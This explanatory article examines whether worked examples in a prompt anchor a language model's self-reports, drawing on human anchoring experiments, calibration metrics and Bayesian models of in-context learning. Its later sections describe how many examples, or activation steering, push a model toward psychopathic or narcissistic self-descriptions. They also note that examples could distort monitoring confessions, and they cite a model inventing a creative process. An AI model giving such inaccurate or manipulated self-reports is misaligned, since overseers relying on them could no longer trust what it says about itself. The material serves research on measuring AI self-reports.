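# When in-context examples change what an AI model reports about itself

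## Anchors, in-context examples and what a model says about itself

Anchoring is the tendency for a judgement to move towards a number seen beforehand. People first asked whether a river is longer or shorter than 8,000 km tend to give higher estimates of its length than people first asked about 2,000 km. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, defines it as "the assimilation of a numeric judgement to a previously considered standard". That standard is the anchor, and it can be a statement as well as a number. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by repeatedly predicting what comes next from the text so far. A number earlier in that text could plausibly have a similar effect, even when the judgement is about the model itself.

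Suppose a model that answers general-knowledge questions normally reports 85% confidence when a user asks how sure it is. A researcher puts a few worked examples before the real question, each with a question, an answer and a stated confidence of 75%. The researcher then repeats the test with examples that all give 55%, and again with 25%. The model and the real question stay the same, so the researcher can see how far the reported confidence moves from 85% as the examples change.

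One hypothesis is that examples change a model's self-report only if they are plausible to the model. The idea comes from research on people, in which absurd anchors often shift answers proportionally less than believable ones.

### Examples and self-reports

An in-context example is a worked question and answer placed in the prompt before the real question. Each example is called a "shot", and a prompt with several is "few-shot". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which traces the technique to a 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues, illustrates it with a prompt that pairs a few English words with their French equivalents and ends with "cheese" left untranslated. The model should continue with "fromage" without being told to translate. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the model's output depends on the examples and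 the question together, while its parameters (the numbers fixed by training) do not change. Any effect the examples have on the 85% therefore comes through the text alone, and the old report should return if they are deleted.

An in-context example of stated confidence shows the model both a format and a value. The person writing the example often wants to show only the format, such as a percentage on its own line after the answer, but has to pick a specific percentage to do so.

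A self-report is a model's statement about itself. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count statements about a model's nature, inner workings or behaviour as self-reports. Examples include a model's stated confidence in an answer and its descriptions of its own traits, tolerance for risk or intentions. Such statements can be fluent but baseless. When Comșa and Shanahan had Google's Gemini write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They argue that Gemini was most likely mimicking how human writers talk about their work.

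The elephant story lacks grounding. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) counts a description as grounded if it causally depends on the thing it describes, so that a different internal state would have produced a different description. A true description can still be ungrounded. For example, a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer (the standard design for language models) because training taught it that sentence, without inspecting its own architecture. Format imitation is the opposite of a grounded report, because the model copies the pattern or values of the examples and the state or behaviour it describes plays no part.

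The 85% case is ambiguous. Suppose that after the 55% examples the model reports 80% on questions it nearly always gets right and 60% on ones it often gets wrong. The examples have lowered its reports, but the reports are still higher for questions it is more likely to get right. If it reports 55% on everything, its reports no longer show any difference between the questions.

### Two kinds of confidence

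A model's confidence can mean at least two things, and examples may affect them differently. One is the probability the model assigns to its answer. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). On a multiple-choice question, it might put 0.62 on "B" and divide the rest among the other letters. For longer answers, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that answers don't score low just because they are long. Another is stated confidence, the figure the model writes when a prompt asks for one, such as "85%".

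A model's stated confidence can disagree with its internal probabilities, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating them as interchangeable. Users see only the text. Kumaran (2026) points out in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that for many widely deployed models, stated confidence is also the only confidence measure outsiders can get, because the internal probabilities are not accessible.

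A model generates the figure "85%" as tokens, in the same way as any other text. Several examples ending in "55%" could therefore make it more likely to write "55" without changing the probability of the answer "B". That probability is not a fixed measure either, because, as Kim and Kang stress, an answer's score depends on the text before it. To find out whether examples changed the model's assessment or only its choice of digits, a researcher has to measure both the stated figure and the answer's probability under the same prompt.

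### Measuring the pull

The usual measure is the anchoring index. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, set out the method for human subjects, and Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, apply the index to language models:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

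Suppose the median answer to the river question is 5,000 km after the 8,000 km anchor and 3,500 km after the 2,000 km anchor. The estimates differ by 1,500 km and the anchors by 6,000 km, so the index is 1,500/6,000, or 0.25. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the estimates differ by as much as the anchors do.

If we know the model's unanchored answer, we can calculate a similar ratio for a single anchor by dividing the distance the report moved by the distance between the unanchored answer and the anchor. For example, if the 75% examples lower the report from 85% to 80%, it has moved 5 of the 10 points toward the anchor, so the ratio is 0.5.

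Neither ratio shows whether the shift was a mistake, because examples can carry information. If the example questions resemble the real one and their answers are often wrong, lower confidence may be sensible. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) separates mistaken shifts from sensible ones by presenting identical anchors in two ways, once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as figures from a "reliable reference source". A careful judge should respond only to the anchors from the reference source, though a model that already knows the exact answer may reasonably ignore both.

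The hypothesis also needs a definition of plausible that does not depend on the outcome. Otherwise one could call any example that failed to move the report implausible, and the hypothesis could never be wrong. The plausible range is the set of values a judge would accept as possible answers before seeing an anchor. Jacowitz and Kahneman's procedure suggests a way to estimate it. They had a separate group estimate each quantity with no anchor, then set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. A researcher can similarly ask a model the confidence question a hundred times without examples and look at the spread of its answers. This spread is only an approximation, because a model might accept values it rarely writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that off-the-shelf reasoning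 models tend to state a few high values whatever the question. A finer measure is the model's prior, meaning the probability it assigns to each value or self-description before any example appears.

### Calibration and discrimination

Whether a shift does harm depends on what the confidence is used for. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so about 80% of the answers marked 80% should be correct. The standard measure is expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right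 answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half (Grimbly, 2026, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*). Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

A model can do well on calibration and have no discrimination. If it answers 100 questions, gets 90 right and reports 90% confidence every time, its confidence matches its accuracy exactly and its calibration error is zero. But all 90 × 10 = 900 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 450/900, or 0.5. *CALIBER* (2026) makes the same point about a model that predicts its average accuracy for every question.

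Suppose a second model also gets 90 right, but reports 95% on 80 questions, of which it gets 76 right, and 70% on the other 20, of which it gets 14 right. It is just as well calibrated (76/80 is 95% and 14/20 is 70%), and its AUROC is about 0.72. Someone with time to check 20 answers would find 6 of the 10 mistakes by checking the ones marked 70%. With the constant 90%, they would have to choose 20 answers at random and would find 2 mistakes on average.

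Examples can therefore do two kinds of damage. If they lower every report by 5 points, the reports keep their ranking and the AUROC does not change, but if they replace every report with 55%, the ranking is lost. Examples can also improve calibration without making the reports any better at identifying wrong answers. For instance, if the model that normally reports 85% is right only 75% of the time, copying 75% from the examples removes its calibration error.

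### Four predictions

The table uses invented figures to show four ways the report might change as the examples become more extreme. Each entry gives the new report and, in brackets, how far it has moved from 85% towards the example, as a share of the total distance.

| Prediction | Examples at 75% | Examples at 55% | Examples at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying without limit | 80% (0.50) | 70% (0.50) | 55% (0.50) |
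| Levelling off | 80% (0.50) | 75% (0.33) | 75% (0.17) |
| Shrinking share | 80% (0.50) | 73% (0.40) | 67% (0.30) |
| Falling back | 80% (0.50) | 76% (0.30) | 84% (0.02) |

Copying without limit would make sense if the mere presence of a number makes it more likely to appear in the answer, whatever it means. In the extreme case, the share is 1 and the reports match the examples at 75%, 55% and 25%. Levelling off fits a proposal about people that Mussweiler and colleagues discuss, in which a person starts from an unacceptable anchor and adjusts until reaching the first acceptable value. If the lowest acceptable confidence were 75%, examples at 55% and 25% would both leave the report at 75%. The share would shrink if the model gave less weight to less credible examples, with no sharp cut-off. Falling back makes sense if the model treats examples as hints about the right answer, because an absurd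 hint gives it no reason to change its report. A probabilistic calculation can produce more than one of these patterns, depending on what the model assumes about where the examples came from.

All four patterns give the same result for the 75% examples, so a test that uses only mild examples cannot tell them apart. A declining share rules out only copying without limit. Distinguishing the other three also requires comparing the size of the movement as the examples become more extreme. The movement keeps growing under a shrinking share, stops growing under levelling off and shrinks under falling back. The two-anchor index is misleading here. In the falling-back row, anchors of 75% and 25% give (80 − 84) ÷ 50, or −0.08, which suggests that the examples pushed the report away from them, when both sets pulled it down. Jacowitz and Kahneman placed their anchors towards opposite ends of the unanchored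 estimates, but in the 85% case both anchors lie below the default, so the share measured from that default is safer.

Read literally, "only within what the model finds plausible" implies falling back. Implausible examples should have no effect, so the report should return to about 85%. On a looser reading, the limit applies to the report rather than to the examples. An absurd example may then still move the report, but never past the edge of the plausible range, so the report levels off. A shrinking share fits neither reading, because the 25% examples still move the report further than the 55% ones did. It would show that plausibility matters, which is a weaker claim than "only". The comparison with people also supports only this weaker claim when absurd anchors merely move them less in proportion.

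### Who depends on the answer

Models' self-reports already inform decisions. A system can use stated confidence to choose which questions to pass to a human. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a monitoring tool in which a model is trained to write a separate account of how well it followed its instructions, including any shortcuts it took. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used self-rated sentiment from automated interviews in its 2026 welfare assessment of Mythos 5.1. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) argue that before such numbers inform decisions about safety or welfare, someone has to establish that they measure the state in question.

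If a model copies its examples without limit, whoever writes them strongly influences the result. A template carelessly filled with 95% answers would make an unsure model look confident, and examples in which every model reports full compliance might similarly distort a confession. If the effect levels off, the error has a maximum, which an evaluator could estimate by trying a few extreme examples. If the model instead moves a shrinking share of the distance toward the examples, only the ends of the scale limit the error. If the effect falls back, absurd examples would do almost nothing, but believable ones would still change the report. Well-meaning evaluators are most likely to write believable examples, and a reviewer reading the prompt would see nothing odd about them.

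## Experiments with people on plausible and extreme anchors

The idea that absurd anchors move people less in proportion comes largely from experiments with lotteries. In *The limits of anchoring* (Chapman and Johnson, 1994), people valued lotteries after considering an amount of money. Implausibly extreme amounts had a proportionally smaller effect than amounts close to the lottery's expected value (its average payout). Lotteries suit this test because the plausible range is clear, since it makes no sense to demand more for a ticket than its top prize or less than its lowest. *Incorporating the Irrelevant* (Chapman and Johnson, 2000), a review of the field, reports that anchors outside this range still shifted people's selling prices. One experiment used anchors of up to 28 times the expected value, which would be $1,400 for a ticket with an even chance of winning $100 or nothing.

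A smaller share rules out only copying without limit, so it also matters whether the estimates kept moving as the anchors became more absurd.

### Impossible ages and a 45,000 km river

In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), Strack and Mussweiler used anchors far outside the plausible range. They asked some German students whether Gandhi died before or after age 140, and others whether he died before or after age 9. Then they asked both groups how old he was when he died. The students given 140 guessed 66.7 on average, and those given 9 guessed 50.1.

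The experiment had 67 participants and eight questions of this kind, each with a plausible and an implausible pair of anchors. The plausible anchors were about one standard deviation from the average guess of people who saw no anchor, and most of the implausible ones were more than ten standard deviations away. Across the eight questions, the plausible pairs separated people's estimates by 0.17 standard deviations and the implausible pairs by 0.42. The difference between the two effects fell just short of statistical significance, so Strack and Mussweiler concluded only that implausible anchors worked at least as well as plausible ones.

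This sounds like the opposite of the lottery result, but the two teams measured different things. Strack and Mussweiler looked at how far apart the estimates ended up. Chapman and Johnson compared the movement with the size of the anchor. The average estimates in Strack and Mussweiler's appendix make it possible to calculate an anchoring index for each question:

| Question | Plausible anchors | Index | Implausible anchors | Index |
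|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a whale (m) | 21 and 49 | 1.11 | 0.2 and 900 | 0.13 |
| Antarctic winter temperature (°C) | −43 and −17 | 0.75 | −210 and 45 | 0.09 |
| Leonardo da Vinci's year of birth | 1391 and 1698 | 0.43 | 300 BC and 1952 | −0.08 |
| Altitude of the city of Ulm (m) | 150 and 320 | 0.25 | −1,700 and 10,500 | 0.01 |
| Aristotle's year of birth | 490 BC and 220 BC | 0.24 | 25,000 BC and 1832 | 0.04 |
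| Length of the river Elbe (km) | 550 and 890 | 0.09 | 25 and 45,000 | 0.22 |
| Einstein's first visit to the US | 1905 and 1939 | −0.30 | 1215 and 1992 | 0.01 |
| Gandhi's age | 64 and 79 | −2.11 | 9 and 140 | 0.13 |

These figures use averages instead of medians, with only about 17 people per anchor, so single rows are unreliable. The students who considered a plausible 64 for Gandhi gave an average of 99.6, which looks like an outlier or a misprint. Still, the index falls to less than a fifth of its former size on each of the first five questions. Strack and Mussweiler's results, measured as a share, therefore mostly agree with Chapman and Johnson's.

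The Elbe is the clear exception. It is 1,165 km long, but after the 45,000 km anchor the average estimate was about 10,125 km, longer than any river on Earth. Four students answering near 40,000 km could produce that average by themselves, so it may come from a few people who treated the anchor as a realistic length.

A better test compares an impossible anchor with an even more extreme one. *A meta-cognitive account for the impact of implausible suggestions on estimations* (Egidi and Hasson, 2009) describes a 2001 study in which Mussweiler and Strack did this with estimates of Gandhi's age. People guessed higher after considering 214 than after considering 86, but 271 led to much the same estimates as 214, so the effect levelled off. In experiments on starting salaries, a high anchor and an extremely high one both led people to offer more than a control group did. This counts against the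 effect disappearing at extreme anchors, but it doesn't show whether the effect had stopped growing.

In Egidi and Hasson's own experiments, by contrast, the more extreme anchor led to higher estimates. They asked American students to estimate quantities such as the top speed of a Pontiac Solstice, a sports car, or the number of storeys in the Petronas Towers. Other students had already estimated the maximum for each category, such as the height of the tallest skyscraper ever built. The lower anchor was one standard deviation above the average estimate of that maximum, and the higher anchor was four standard deviations above it. If people retreat only to the edge of the plausible range, their estimates should end up at the maximum after either anchor. In an experiment with 154 students, however, estimates averaged 0.93 standard deviations above the maximum after the lower anchor and 2.45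 after the higher one. In another, with 167 students, the figures were 1.03 and 2.14. Raising the anchor by three standard deviations therefore raised estimates by about 1.5 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.1 in the second.

These anchors probably did not seem absurd to everyone. In an earlier experiment, Egidi and Hasson let students agree or disagree with the anchor, and they agreed in 26% of their responses. Confidence in the maximum was also low, around 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who barely knows how fast cars can go has no firm upper limit in mind and may accept values well above the group's average guess.

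The third pattern, falling back, also has some support. *What have I just done?* (Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz, 2015) cites experiments from 2001 in which Wegener and colleagues found a smaller difference between people's answers after high and low anchors when the anchors were implausible. Levelling off would have kept that difference the same, and a shrinking share would have increased it.

### Explanations and what they predict at the extremes

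The oldest explanation is adjustment, which gives rise to the levelling-off prediction. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) describe it as a loop in which people check whether a value is plausible and move further from the anchor if it isn't. Someone who starts from 140 when estimating Gandhi's age might come down in steps and stop at 95. Starting from 200 takes more or bigger steps but ends in the same place. Adjustment also predicts more anchoring where the plausible range is wide, and Chapman and Johnson's review credits Quattrone and colleagues with finding this in 1981.

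Adjustment does not explain why plausible anchors work, because a person who finds an anchor acceptable has no reason to adjust from it. Strack and Mussweiler point to an experiment in which Northcraft and Neale showed people a house with a listing price of $74,900. Anchors between $65,900 and $83,900 all affected the valuations. Adjustment also does not explain how an anchor can change people's views before they give their own estimate. Only about 15% of unanchored guesses fell below Jacowitz and Kahneman's low anchors. But Chapman and Johnson note that when Jacowitz and Kahneman asked other people whether the true value was below the low anchor, far more than 15% said yes.

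If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stop closer to the anchor. Röseler and colleagues tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no such effect. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing anchors of half or twice the true length, and some had only two minutes for a list of 30. Anchoring was strong, with estimates about 1,567 km longer after high anchors than after low ones, but it was not significantly stronger under the time limit.

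This result weakens the case for adjustment but does not settle the question. People with the time limit took less than half as long as the others, but they did not report feeling more rushed. In two of the other studies, which used unusual response formats, the anchoring effect largely or wholly disappeared, leaving little or no effect for time pressure to increase. Half or twice the true length is also a mild anchor, and people might still adjust step by step from an extreme one.

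Strack and Mussweiler's alternative explanation, selective accessibility, is that answering the comparison question brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, which are then the easiest to recall when making an estimate. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person might imagine a river that long, perhaps by picturing the United States from north to south, and so think of facts that fit a long river. A person can reject an anchor of 25,000 miles without doing this, because no river is that long. The students' response times fitted this explanation. They answered comparison questions about Gandhi and the other items faster when the anchor was implausible, but then took longer to produce an estimate, presumably because they had recalled nothing useful.

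In the version of the theory that Egidi and Hasson describe, an absurd anchor can still have an effect because the person first replaces it with the limit of the category, such as 117 years for a human life. The person then considers whether Gandhi came close to that limit and remembers, for instance, pictures of him as an old man. Since 214 and 271 are both replaced by the same limit, this version also predicts that the effect levels off.

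Chapman and Johnson's review describes some direct evidence for selective accessibility. People asked whether Germany's average temperature was above or below 20°C recognised words such as "hot" and "sun" faster, while those asked about 5°C were faster with "cold" and "snow". Asking people for reasons against the anchor also reduced its effect. But Röseler and colleagues consider the theory falsified, citing later work, including failed replications of one of its key results.

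Wegener, Blankenship and colleagues (2010), in *Elaboration and numerical anchoring*, draw instead on research on attitude change. They treat an anchor as somewhat like a position someone else is arguing for. A listener may move towards a moderate claim but reject an extreme one, or stop trusting whoever made it. Influence should then grow with distance up to a point and fall back beyond it. This would account for the weaker effect of implausible anchors in the 2001 experiments.

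Frederick and Mochon proposed the theory of scale distortion in 2012. *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* (Harris and Speekenbrink, 2016) explains that, under this theory, an anchor changes what the numbers mean to a person, while the person's impression of the object stays the same. After someone has thought about 5 lb, 1,000 lb feels heavier than it did before, so they may picture the same giraffe as everyone else but choose a smaller number for its weight. An anchor can do this without being a possible answer, so nothing in the theory limits the effect to plausible anchors. The size of the effect at the extremes depends on how fast the distortion grows, which the basic theory doesn't specify.

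Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, argue that people dislike giving answers that feel extreme, and that an anchor makes answers far from it feel extreme. In one of their seven studies, people predicted the total score of basketball games, starting from an expert's prediction. The last digit of each person's phone number determined the maximum they could move from that prediction. When the maximum was 6 points, 44% moved by 6. When it was 15, 57% moved by at least 6. Adjustment doesn't predict this difference, because an arbitrary maximum further out should not affect people who stop at the first plausible value.

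Extremeness aversion also gives no special role to the plausible range. Every sensible answer is far from an absurd anchor, so people might compromise by answering somewhat closer to it than they otherwise would. The main experiments mostly used realistic anchors, such as expert predictions and current share prices, so they did not test this.

Egidi and Hasson's explanation is that people may doubt their own knowledge. They imagine two people who both put the maximum human age at 125, but only one is certain of it. Given an anchor of 214, the certain person should return to 125, while the other may wonder whether people can live longer than that and stay closer to the anchor. As anchors get more extreme, confident people's estimates should therefore level off, while unsure people's should keep moving. In two experiments, the more extreme anchor did have less effect on topics where people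 were surer of the maximum. But confidence was low even on those topics, averaging 2.58 out of 7, compared with 1.9 on the others. Egidi and Hasson also expected greater confidence about the particular item, such as a BMW rather than a Pontiac, to protect people from the anchor's effect, but it did not.

*The Unthinking or Confident Extremist?*, with 6,767 participants, found that people with extreme political views were less influenced than moderates by anchors the experimenters supplied. One of its three studies traced the difference to belief superiority, the conviction that one's own opinions are better than other people's, which a person can hold without knowing the answer.

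The evidence is mixed on whether knowledge helps people resist anchors. Cheek and colleagues cite research in which Americans resisted anchors better on questions about the United States than on questions about India, and Indians did the reverse. But they also cite studies in which judges, doctors and estate agents were susceptible to anchors in their own fields, even to clearly irrelevant numbers.

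### Different scales and missing comparisons

In most of these experiments, the anchor and the answer used the same units. Chapman and Johnson's 1994 experiments suggested that anchoring requires this. They asked people how much money, or how many extra years of life, they would want for giving up various consumer goods. Anchors affected answers only when both were in dollars or both were in years.

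According to Chapman and Johnson's review, Kahneman and Knetsch found something similar in Toronto in 1993. They asked some residents whether they would pay $25 to clean up some lakes, and others whether they would pay $200. Residents who then estimated the average contribution said $14 after the low anchor and $36 after the high one. Others instead estimated what percentage of residents would pay $100. They said 24% after the low anchor and 29% after the high one, which showed no anchoring effect.

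An anchor can have less effect when it refers to a different dimension, even if the unit is the same. Strack and Mussweiler asked students about the height or width of the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin, with anchors of 25 m and 150 m. When the second question was about the same dimension as the first, estimates averaged 30 m with the low anchor and 82.5 m with the high one. When it switched between height and width, they averaged 32.3 m and 45 m. Simply having a number of metres in mind cannot explain this difference, although the groups were tiny.

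Harris and Speekenbrink showed that an anchor can affect an estimate on a different scale when people are asked to compare the two quantities. In an online experiment with 835 people, those who saw no anchor estimated a giraffe's weight at 1,131 lb on average. Those who first estimated an elephant's weight in tons gave a similar average, 1,065 lb. When people also had to say whether a giraffe weighs more or less than an elephant, the average rose to 1,588 lb. In another experiment, comparing a giraffe's weight with a wolf's lowered estimates of the giraffe's height from 19.8 to 16.5 feet.

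Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, found that an anchor can also influence people's estimates without a comparison question, if they pay enough attention to the number. According to Chapman and Johnson's review, five pages of calculations with large numbers raised people's later estimates of cancer rates, while a single page did not. These experiments are closer than the Gandhi questions to a prompt with worked examples of stated confidence, because such a prompt contains no comparison question but may repeat a number several times, on the same scale as the answer.

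Anchors occasionally push judgements away from them. When Strack and Mussweiler asked whether the Antarctic winter was warmer or colder than −20°C or −50°C, and then asked about Hawaii, the higher anchor led to slightly lower estimates of Hawaii's temperature. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. One explanation is that people notice the anchor and correct for it too much. Brewer and Chapman (2003) doubt that this explains some results from 1978, because that experiment mixed the anchors in with the items to be judged, so participants could not have noticed which ones to correct for. None of the four predictions includes a contrast effect.

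### Judgements about oneself

Cervone and Peake (1986) found that anchors affect people's judgments of their own abilities. They showed 62 undergraduates a seemingly random value representing a high or low level of performance, then asked how well they could do on a problem-solving task. Students who saw the high value rated their abilities highest, those who saw the low value rated them lowest, and a control group fell in between. A second experiment with 23 high school students gave the same result.

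The students then did the task, and those who had seen the high value persisted longest. The anchor had changed their behaviour as well as their self-assessments, which made those assessments partly self-fulfilling. This complicates any test that checks a self-report against later behaviour, because the two can agree even if an arbitrary number influenced both.

Cheek and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Carroll, Petrusic and Leth-Steensen in which anchors also shifted people's confidence in their own performance on a perceptual task. They describe a 1975 experiment in which Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them false scores. After the experimenter explained that the scores were invented, people given high scores still thought they had done better than those given low ones.

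Numbers in a question can also change what people report having done. In a 1975 study that Cheek and colleagues describe, Loftus asked people how many other headache products they had tried. Those given the options "1? 2? 3?" reported fewer products than those given "1? 5? 10?". The psychologist Norbert Schwarz has argued that people may treat numbers in a question as information because they assume the person asking chose them for a reason. Someone unsure how many products is normal could reasonably take the options as a clue.

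Cheek and colleagues tested whether such clues fully explain anchoring by using anchors that nobody could mistake for a hint. They had people solve 22 easy sums and then asked how many they had got right, analysing only those who had got all 22 right. In a separate task, students climbed 23 stairs and immediately estimated the number. Each task had a version with mild anchors and one with extreme anchors, including negative numbers. The table shows the results for the high anchors. The figures in brackets show how far estimates moved towards the anchor, as a share of the distance between the unanchored estimate and the anchor.

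| Task | Estimate with no anchor | After a mild high anchor | After an extreme high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 sums solved | 15.9 | anchor 33: 29.2 (0.78) | anchor 172: 24.1 (0.05) |
| 23 stairs climbed | 23.2 | anchor 35: 28.0 (0.41) | anchor 77: 34.5 (0.21) |

The share fell on both tasks, but the movement grew on the stairs, from about 5 to about 11, as we would expect if the share shrinks. On the sums, the movement partly fell back, from about 13 to about 8. This may be because 172 is nearly eight times the true number of sums, while 77 is little more than three times the true number of stairs. People who have just done 22 sums can tell that they did not do 172, but few people know how many stairs a flight can have.

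These comparisons are rough because the extreme versions had no control group. The shares rely on unanchored estimates from the mild versions, in which different people took part. Oddly, estimates after the negative anchors (−128 sums and −31 stairs) were higher than those unanchored estimates, so the groups may have differed from the start. The difference between the extreme anchors on the sums also lost statistical significance when Cheek and colleagues included the 66 people they had excluded, most of whom had presumably made a mistake or failed an attention check. The stairs results are therefore stronger evidence that an absurd anchor can change what people report about something they did moments ago.

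Finally, Cheek and colleagues compared self-knowledge with knowledge of someone else. In each pair of students, one solved 18 mazes while the other watched, and both estimated how many the solver had finished. Anchors of 9 and 27 influenced solvers and observers equally, so doing the task gave no protection against them. However, the observers had watched every maze and may have known just as much about the number.

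### Which prediction fits people

A shrinking share fits the experiments best, though no single prediction fits all of them. Copying without limit fits poorly because the index usually falls sharply once the anchors become absurd. Complete falling back also fits poorly, because ages of 9 and 140, a flight of 77 stairs and lottery prices above the top prize all still had an effect.

The effect of more extreme anchors seems to depend mainly on how firmly a person knows where the plausible range ends. When people know the limit well, as with the human lifespan, the effect levels off. When they know it poorly, as with the speed of cars or the number of stairs in a flight, more extreme anchors keep moving their estimates, sometimes past what other people consider the maximum. The effect partly declined with the sums and in the 2001 experiments by Wegener and colleagues, possibly because people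 actively rejected the anchors. Strack and Mussweiler expected that someone who knows the answer would give it whatever the anchor, as when a woman is asked whether she is older or younger than 40 and then asked her age, but they noted that nobody had tested such cases.

The experiments therefore don't support the literal hypothesis that only plausible anchors have an effect, but they do support the weaker claim that implausibility reduces an anchor's influence in proportion to its distance. The self-judgement experiments also show that people can be unsure of the answer even when the question is about themselves. An absurd anchor should affect a self-report least when the person is already sure of a definite answer, and most when they have to work one out on the spot.

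## A probabilistic account of when examples should change a report

The experiments with people measured how far anchors move estimates, but not how far they should. Bayes' rule specifies how much new evidence should change a belief, so we can use it to answer that question once we specify what the examples are evidence of. Several research groups think in-context learning approximates this rule. If so, a model's response to an implausible example should depend on how improbable the example seemed beforehand and on how much evidence the prompt contains.

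### Examples as clues about the text

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents tend to keep to one subject and format. To predict a document well, a model has to work out which kind it is, a hidden property that they call a latent concept. In their example, a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gave "Polish" the highest probability. It had no special training on lists like this, but the lines share a concept (name, then nationality) with the many short biographies it had learned from.

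Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the examples = odds before × (probability of the examples under one concept ÷ their probability under the other)

Suppose a model initially treats a confident speaker as nine times as likely as a hesitant one, and a hesitant speaker is three times as likely as a confident one to report 55%. After two examples at 55%, the odds of a hesitant speaker are 1/9 × 3 × 3, or even. After four, they are 9 to 1, so the model's next report should be close to what a hesitant speaker would write.

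This account works best for small models trained from scratch, because the researcher knows the correct prior. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers on tasks such as estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. Depending on their training, the transformers behaved like one of two Bayesian predictors. One assumes the urn is among those in the training data, and the other allows for any mix. A formula that combined the two predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) ran a similar experiment, in which the gap between a transformer's answer and the exact Bayesian answer nearly vanished after three or four examples.

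### How many examples an unlikely trait needs

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, apply the idea to chat models' answers about themselves. They consider a trait, such as narcissism, and its absence. Their formula uses log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model answers as someone with the trait would. Log odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, −4 means about 1.8% and +4 about 98.2%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

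log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- N is the number of examples in the prompt, all of which fit the trait.
- b is the log odds with no examples and no steering, so it represents the prior. The less plausible the trait, the more negative b is.
- γ (gamma) is the strength of the evidence from the examples.
- α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is a discount for repetition.
- m is the strength of any activation steering, which means adding a direction to the model's internal activations to change its output. Without steering, m is 0.
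- a is how strongly the trait responds to steering.

If every example counted fully, α would be 0 and the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Earlier studies had found diminishing returns, so Bigelow and colleagues adopted a discount from Wurgaft and colleagues' work. With α at 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, so 100 examples provide ten times as much evidence as one.

The model becomes more likely than not to answer in line with the trait when the log odds pass 0. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

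N* = [−(a·m + b) ÷ γ]^(1/(1−α))

With γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering, the exponent is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. A trait with b = −4 therefore needs 4² = 16 examples, and one with b = −8 needs 8² = 64. The table gives the probability of a trait-consistent answer as examples are added.

| Examples | Trait with b = −4 | Trait with b = −8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 50% | 1.8% |
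| 64 | 98% | 50% |
| 144 | 99.97% | 98% |

With 144 examples, the model would answer in line with the second trait 98% of the time. A researcher who used only four would see the first trait respond and the second barely move, and might wrongly conclude that the second was too implausible for examples to affect. Steering can replace some of the examples. If it adds 4 to the log odds, the second trait also crosses over at 16 examples.

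In this account, a less plausible trait requires more examples, but only a trait with a prior probability of exactly zero is out of reach. Xie and colleagues' proof excludes that case by assuming that every concept has a nonzero prior probability. Training a model to be a helpful assistant does not seem to reduce any prior to zero. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a related formula to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and to the version trained to follow instructions. On three personality tests, this training had lowered the prior for the unwanted trait, but enough examples still overcame the lower prior.

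### The test on yes-or-no statements

Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula with questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", followed by a statement. They used five existing sets of 1,000 questions, covering psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They chose these traits because models give them a low prior probability. Each example in the prompt paired a question with the answer a person with the trait would give. For half the statements in each set that answer was "No", so a model could not match the trait just by repeating "Yes".

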